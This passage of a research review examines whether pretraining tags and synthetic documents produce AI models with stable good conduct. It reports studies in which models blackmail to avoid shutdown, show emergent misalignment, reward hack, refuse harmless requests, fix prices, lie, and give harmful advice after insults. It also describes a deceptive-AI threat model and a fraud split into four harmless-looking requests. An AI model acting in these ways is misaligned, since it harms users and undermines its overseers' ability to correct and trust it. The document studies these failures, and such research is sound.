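To test steering, the researchers requested one of 100 concepts at a time. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, fluency and adherence to the user's instruction. Mancelle-3B expressed the concepts more strongly than Pythia-2.8B, a model of similar size, did with any of four standard steering methods, and its text stayed fluent. It expressed them about as strongly as Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B did when prompted, although those models were trained on more than 20 times as many tokens. The overall quality of its answers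 was lower than theirs. A version of Pythia fine-tuned to follow steering instructions in its prompt expressed the concepts more strongly than Mancelle-3B.

Mancelle's main advantage was its resistance to adversarial text intended to remove the concept. In one automated test, Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its concept score. The fine-tuned Pythia kept 85%, and another version that received its settings as a list, as in SteerLM, kept 73%. Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, steered by prompts alone, kept 26% and 19%. Directly altering the model's internal activity, however, weakened Mancelle's steering about as much as it weakened the other methods.

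These models differ in both training data and design, so a comparison at the smaller size is more informative. The researchers trained an ordinary model on the same data as Mancelle-400M, with almost the same number of parameters. After various attacks, Mancelle-400M's concept score was between 1.25 and 1.50, while the ordinary model's was never above 0.83.

Mancelle-3B was modestly less capable than the comparable Pythia model, scoring 35.0% against 38.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The researchers attribute the difference to repeating 54 billion tokens nearly ten times, which they did to reduce labelling. Labelling took 5–10% of their computing. Without the repetition, it would have taken about half as much computing as the pretraining.

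Each steering test requested only one concept, so the results show that a tag can override conflicting text, but not that two tags can combine. Still, Mancelle-3B trained on far more combinations than two binary tags can provide. Its 844 tags make 355,746 possible pairs, and a segment with a dozen positive tags covers 66 of them. If the pairs were spread evenly over 420 million such segments, each would occur nearly 80,000 times. The actual distribution is much less even, and some pairs may never occur, but the review experiments suggest that the variety of combinations should help a model learn what each tag means by itself.

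A developer could add skill and conduct labels to such a vocabulary, so that the model trains on each label alongside hundreds of subjects and styles. To test whether this helps with unseen pairs, the developer could choose two properties, remove every segment that has both, train the model on the rest, and then request them together.

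## Whether a pair of tags selects a restrained character

The fourth premise is that the tags bring out a stable character whose good conduct extends to new situations. If this is false, a model could learn to combine the two tags perfectly and still help with a fraud unlike anything in its training data. Whether the premise is right depends on what a model learns from a tag.

### A property of sentences or evidence about the author

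A tag might only affect wording. The model learns what wording tends to follow "good" and makes it more likely, without changing how it predicts the writer's motives or later decisions. A tag could also be evidence about the author. Honest sentences come more often from honest people, so the model may infer that the writer is honest and predict what else such a person would write.

Let $a$ stand for a type of author. With the conduct tag set to "good", the model predicts

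$$P(y \mid c, \text{good}) = \sum_a P(a \mid c, \text{good})\,P(y \mid c, a, \text{good}).$$

A tag that only selects sentences changes the last factor, while one that is evidence about the author also changes $P(a \mid c, \text{good})$, which can affect behaviour that no tag marked.

One tag is usually weak evidence of an author's character. Suppose that 99% of an honest accountant's sentences earn the good tag, and so do 90% of a crook's, because even a crook does a lot of ordinary bookkeeping (the numbers are invented). Starting from even odds, one good tag raises the probability of an honest author to 52%. Twenty in a row raise it to 87%, if each is independent evidence. Dearnaley's reply that aligned behaviour is common sentence by sentence therefore has a drawback, since behaviour that nearly everyone shows reveals little about anyone's character. Tags could not distinguish the honest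 accountant from a crook who wrote only acceptable sentences, because the crook would earn as many good tags.

### A plan made of harmless sentences

The finance director doesn't have to ask for a fraudulent side letter outright. The same scheme could arrive as four requests on four different days:

1. Ship the spare stock to a distributor before the quarter ends, and record the sale.
2. Write the distributor a courteous letter allowing it to return unsold goods within 90 days.
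3. File all letters to distributors with the legal department.
4. Send the auditors the contents of the sales folder.

Each request is ordinary business on its own, but carrying them all out means recording a sale that the distributor can reverse and keeping the auditors from seeing the letter that proves it can be reversed. A classifier that reads one sentence at a time would mark every sentence as good, so a model that only selects good sentences would write them all. An honest accountant who remembered the first three requests would object to the fourth, and a model that had inferred an honest author might do the same.

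But the requests are also evidence about the author. An accountant who has already carried out three of them is more likely than average to be knowingly arranging a fraud, so the conversation shifts the model's guess in the opposite direction from the tag. No published experiment appears to have tested which has more influence in a case like this.

The closest experiment is in *Story Imprinting* (2026), which fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of the stories, the person asking for help becomes rude, and the helper stays friendly but gives subtly harmful advice. In ordinary conversations on other subjects, the fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

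In one conversation, a fine-tuned model first gave safe advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping. After an insult, it recommended bypassing the breaker. A conduct tag based on tone would have marked both answers as good.

The model had learned a trait from fewer than 2% of the stories and applied it in a new setting, which supports the idea that models infer characters. The result is less encouraging for the fourth premise, because the inferred character behaves well until someone insults it. Such a character could write many good sentences, so a tag on those sentences can't rule it out.

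### Evidence that models infer characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a general account of this kind of learning. It proposes that a pretrained model can simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users then talk to. On this account, a training example with input $x$ and output $y$ is evidence about what sort of character would respond to $x$ with $y$, and training on the example makes the Assistant more like that character.

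The account explains a puzzling result called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, and the models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, had no such effect. Someone who plants security flaws without being asked is probably careless or malicious, unlike a teacher who writes them for a class.

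The same kind of inference occurs with harmless traits. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century. They also cite evidence from inside GPT-4o, where one pattern of activity largely controls emergent misalignment and also appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in its pretraining data.

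Good conduct can spread as well. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) took a model trained only to be helpful and fine-tuned it on examples that followed a written set of principles, leaving out some categories of harm. The fine-tuned model was significantly safer than the original in the omitted categories too.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) questions existing explanations because they rely on subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internal states and on task-specific training sets. This is a fair objection to the evidence from GPT-4o's internal states. It is weaker against the contrast between unexplained and educational insecure code, which can be seen from behaviour alone.

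Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour its characters explain. They imagine a model trained to keep users engaged that learns to switch characters whenever a user loses interest. None of the characters would aim for engagement, but the system as a whole still would. A model trained heavily on task scores might similarly learn to switch to whichever character scores best, which would make the restraint of any one character matter less.

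### How inference could help or hurt a joint request

If a good conduct tag leads the model to infer that the character is an honest accountant, the model has a reason to refuse the fourth request even though no single sentence in it is dishonest. Some evidence suggests that skill fits easily into such a character. Marks and colleagues cite research that places the Assistant close to helpful, professional human characters in a model's internal space. This closeness already exists after pretraining, so models seem to learn from ordinary text that competence and helpfulness often go together.

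Skill can also bring in other traits. In another experiment in *Story Imprinting*, the characters differed only in whether they had ties to elite universities such as Yale or to less selective ones, and the universities played no part in the stories. After fine-tuning, the Assistant adopted more of the elite characters' behavioural quirks than the others' in one test, and more of their moral beliefs in another. The result shows that models connect a mark of academic status with much else about a person. A tag for high IQ might therefore shift a model's moral opinions towards those of the people who wrote the text with that tag, though the experiment doesn't show that a skill tag has this effect.

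The same paper found that the Assistant learns more from characters who resemble it. When helpful characters had one quirk and dismissive characters had another, the Assistant mostly picked up the helpful characters' quirk. This is a problem for a corpus in which most of the well-behaved writers are amateurs. If a high skill tag makes the model simulate an expert, the amateurs' good conduct may have little effect on how that expert behaves. The model may then revert to the more typical mixture of traits, as models did with incongruous personas.

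Training on task scores may have a more direct effect. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reviews evidence that training on reward hacking shifts a model's behaviour broadly instead of only improving a narrow skill. This makes it more plausible that skill tags assigned by task score would lead a model to cheat on unrelated requests.

A tag could also keep a model from inferring a character from the training text, which could help or hurt. Developers can prevent insecure code in the training data from causing broad misalignment by adding a request for insecure code to each training prompt, a technique called inoculation prompting. The code can then be explained innocently, as the Assistant following instructions. A "bad" tag might similarly account for bad text without affecting the model's other characters.

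By the same logic, if honest text always follows a tag that calls for honesty, the model could learn about writers who are honest only when the tag is present, rather than writers who are honest in general. Inoculation prompting makes this risk plausible, but the experiments with conduct tags haven't tested it. A developer could test it by training one model on honest text with tags and another on the same text without them, then comparing the two on dilemmas that neither has seen.

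### When the likeliest author is an AI

A request for very high skill could change the inferred author in a more serious way. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, set out an argument that has four steps:

1. A capable language model predicts text by working out what situation in the world probably produced it.
2. The stronger the requested work, the more likely it is that an AI produced it.
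3. That AI may be misaligned, and may have written the text to manipulate its readers.
4. The model's best guess at what such an AI would write can be dangerous, even if the model is much less capable than the AI.

Their example for the second step is a request for an exceptionally strong game of chess. Exceptional humans would most likely have played such a game in 1990, but in 2022 a computer almost certainly played any sufficiently strong game.

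For example, suppose that one accounting document in 1,000 is by an AI. If half of the human documents and half of the AI documents meet the requested standard, the chance that a document meeting it is by an AI is still one in 1,000. But if the standard is so high that only one human document in a million meets it, compared with one AI document in ten, AI documents are 100,000 times as likely to qualify. The odds that a qualifying document is by an AI are then about 100 to 1.

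The third step can happen without any text by a misaligned AI in the training data, as long as the model has learned that such an AI could exist and might try to deceive people. Marks and colleagues give an example of a model filling in an AI's character from fiction. When they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock goal in stories about AI takeover, and they consider it extremely implausible that the model's later training encouraged it.

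A conduct tag gives limited protection against selecting a deceptive AI. Suppose the model considers an aligned and a deceptive AI equally likely, and the classifier would label as "good" everything the aligned AI wrote and 98% of what the deceptive one wrote. Setting the tag to "good" then raises the probability of the aligned AI only from 50% to 50.5%. Labelling errors that let skilled people hide misconduct would also help a deceptive AI hide its own.

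The first step is probably the weakest for current models, because it requires them to reason carefully about where a text came from. Hubinger and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 ended an article about AI by attributing it to "an AI writer", but gave a person's name when they asked for the author at the start of the article. They also note that fine-tuning may have biased the model towards describing itself as an AI. The example shows that a model can consider AI authorship, but it doesn't show that a request for better work makes it do so.

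### Asking for aligned AIs, or for less

Hubinger and colleagues consider one option, which is to accept that the author will be an AI and make an aligned one more likely. A developer could write a request that describes a world in which all the major laboratories use a safer method of building AI, or coordinate and test their systems more carefully than they really do. The model would then predict work by an AI from that world.

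The developer still has to know which methods would make an AI safe. If the model assigns no probability to the described method working, a report of its success raises the probability of mistakes or manipulation. Each added detail also makes the described world less probable. A powerful deceptive AI could fake whatever the request describes, so it becomes a relatively better explanation as the request becomes less plausible. For these reasons, Hubinger and colleagues think this approach works better as a backstop than as the main defence.

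Hubinger and colleagues also suggest asking for less skill. A developer would prepare a series of increasingly demanding requests, measure the quality of the output, and stop where it no longer improves. Requests beyond that point raise the probability of an AI author without any gain in skill. This advice transfers easily to skill tags, since the highest label in Cui and colleagues' experiments often wasn't the best one for code. But it means giving up on anything beyond what people could conceivably write, because Hubinger and colleagues see no safe way to get that by conditioning alone.

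### Adding documents about well-behaved AIs

The danger in the third step depends on what kind of AI the model predicts. Developers can change that prediction by writing the missing examples themselves instead of searching for them with tags.

The synthetic examples in *Alignment Pretraining* were of this kind. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, and each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The test questions put an AI in high-stakes situations. For most of the questions, the researchers generated thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations. These documents made up about 1% of the training data. They included news articles, research papers and stories, and they explained why the AI rejected the alternative.

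| Change to the training data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The right-hand column matters most for the fourth premise, because the researchers wrote no documents for those questions. The improvement there suggests the model learned something general about how AIs behave. Removing text about AI helped less than adding good examples, perhaps because a model trained without any examples of AIs in dilemmas has little basis for predicting what an AI would do in one.

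Adding the documents lowered the average score on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. Adding them throughout training lowered it the most, and much of the loss came from two reasoning tests. Adding them only in the last tenth of training lowered it by about 2 points and kept most of the benefit.

The main weakness is the test, in which every question offers two actions and the model only has to pick one. A model could learn that the AI in such questions chooses the responsible option and still be unable to recognise a fraud spread over four polite requests.

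### Installing one character throughout pretraining

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* adds a character's opinions to existing documents instead of writing new documents about AIs. In the main experiment, the researchers took about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus, split evenly by volume of text between harmful and harmless. Another model inserted a short first-person comment, based on a list of principles, at a random point in each document. Every comment follows the same marker that opens the assistant's turn in later training.

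The marker resembles a tag, but it identifies a speaker instead of a property of the text. The model therefore learns what one character thinks about fraud, violence, cooking and everything else in the sample. This gives the character a persistence that per-sentence tags lack. Dearnaley suggested much the same design in 2024, with a dedicated tag around everything an aligned AI says or does.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* compares 3-billion-parameter models trained on these comments from the start of pretraining, only near the end, or not at all. The models trained on them from the start followed the principles best and chose fewer risky actions in moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted. On those dilemmas, they improved on ordinary pretraining by about 18 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for smaller models trained on a fifth as much text. Adding the comments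 only near the end made the models resist jailbreaks but produced no improvement on the dilemmas.

Filtering out the harmful documents didn't produce this character. A model trained without them made no better choices in the dilemmas than the ordinary model and resisted jailbreaks less well than every model trained with comments. In a smaller experiment, the researchers kept the harmful documents as context but trained only on the comments about them, which removed most of the gain in following the principles. This result counts against combining a skill tag with skipping training on text that shows bad conduct, since models seem to learn more from a moral comment if they also learn to predict the text it discusses.

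The character in pretraining doesn't automatically become the Assistant. The gain on moral dilemmas appeared only when later fine-tuning used responses in the same style as the comments, a match the researchers call persona binding. To check that the values came from pretraining, they removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular principle. The model still cited the missing principles 21% as often as usual, while an ordinary model never did.

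The paper also includes an indirect comparison with tagging. Maini and colleagues' model, whose pretraining included a harm tag, complied with fewer jailbreaks than the smaller models with comments. But it refused 33% of harmless requests, compared with at most 17% for those models, and followed the principles least well. The comparison isn't controlled, because Maini and colleagues trained on ten times as much text and changed much more than the tags. Still, it suggests that a model can comply with few harmful requests because it refuses readily, without having the broader values of a restrained character.

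### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Anthropic has used related methods on its own models. An earlier version of Claude would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude on similar scenarios in which it behaved well, but this only reduced misaligned actions from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the values behind the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

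A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, produced the same improvement. Claude takes no action in these conversations, so the training looks quite unlike the test. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, mixed with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

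The difference between 15% and 3% matters for conduct tags. Both sets of responses show the right action, so a classifier that looked only at actions would tag both as good. A tag doesn't add reasons to text that lacks them. A developer could also have the classifier reward good reasoning, but would then depend on how often people write down why they resisted temptation.

Even with this training, the model doesn't fully adopt the character. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude misbehaved considerably more in one scenario when the AI had a different name. The model also gave different answers when asked what it believed and what Claude believes. A name can therefore act somewhat like a tag, and good conduct can depend partly on whether that name is present.

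### What survives later training

Tests of how well good conduct lasts measure different things, so the rows below don't rank the methods:

| Method | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Documents about aligned AIs (*Alignment Pretraining*) | Instructions and preferences | 9% misaligned choices, against 34% without the documents, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless |
| The same | Narrow training on bad examples | No protection against emergent misalignment |
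| A character's comments from the start (*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*) | Chemistry lessons | Values weakened but stayed ahead of other models; resistance to harmful requests fell sharply |
| Documents and stories (Kutasov and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning for harmlessness | The improvement remained |
| Harm tag, rewritten data and SafeBeam (Maini and colleagues) | Mathematics problems | 8.3% of harmful requests succeeded, against 38.8% with standard pretraining |

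In the chemistry experiment, direct harmful requests succeeded about 2% of the time beforehand and 20–60% afterwards, depending on the model. Mixing in 5% as many of the old safety examples brought the rate back to its original level. When the researchers disabled the models' internal mechanism for refusing, resistance to jailbreaks also collapsed, but the models with comments from the start still did better on values. Refusal and values therefore seem to be partly separate, and tests of refusal alone are weak evidence of whether a model has a restrained character.

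None of these experiments shows that the character survives training that rewards misconduct. The reinforcement learning that Kutasov and colleagues tested rewards harmlessness, so it encourages the same behavior as the documents. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where cheating earns a higher score.

### How written examples differ from tags

Written examples, unlike tags, can fill a nearly empty cell. If honest experts rarely appear under extreme pressure in the data, a developer can write thousands of scenes in which they do. The resulting character is also meant to be the default, so users don't have to request it and there is no "bad" tag for an attacker to set. But the developer loses a setting that could be adjusted for each request.

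The two approaches could work together. A developer could have a model write examples of experts who refuse to cheat even when their jobs depend on it, tag the examples as high skill and good conduct, and add them to the corpus. One risk is that if the model's writing is mediocre, the high skill tag comes to mean mediocre work. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* largely avoided a loss of ability, but its comments average only 53 tokens and aren't meant to demonstrate expertise.

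A model whose character was trained this way can still behave badly when given a profit target. Anthropic has applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Yet Marks and colleagues report that when Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximise profits in a simulated business, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations.
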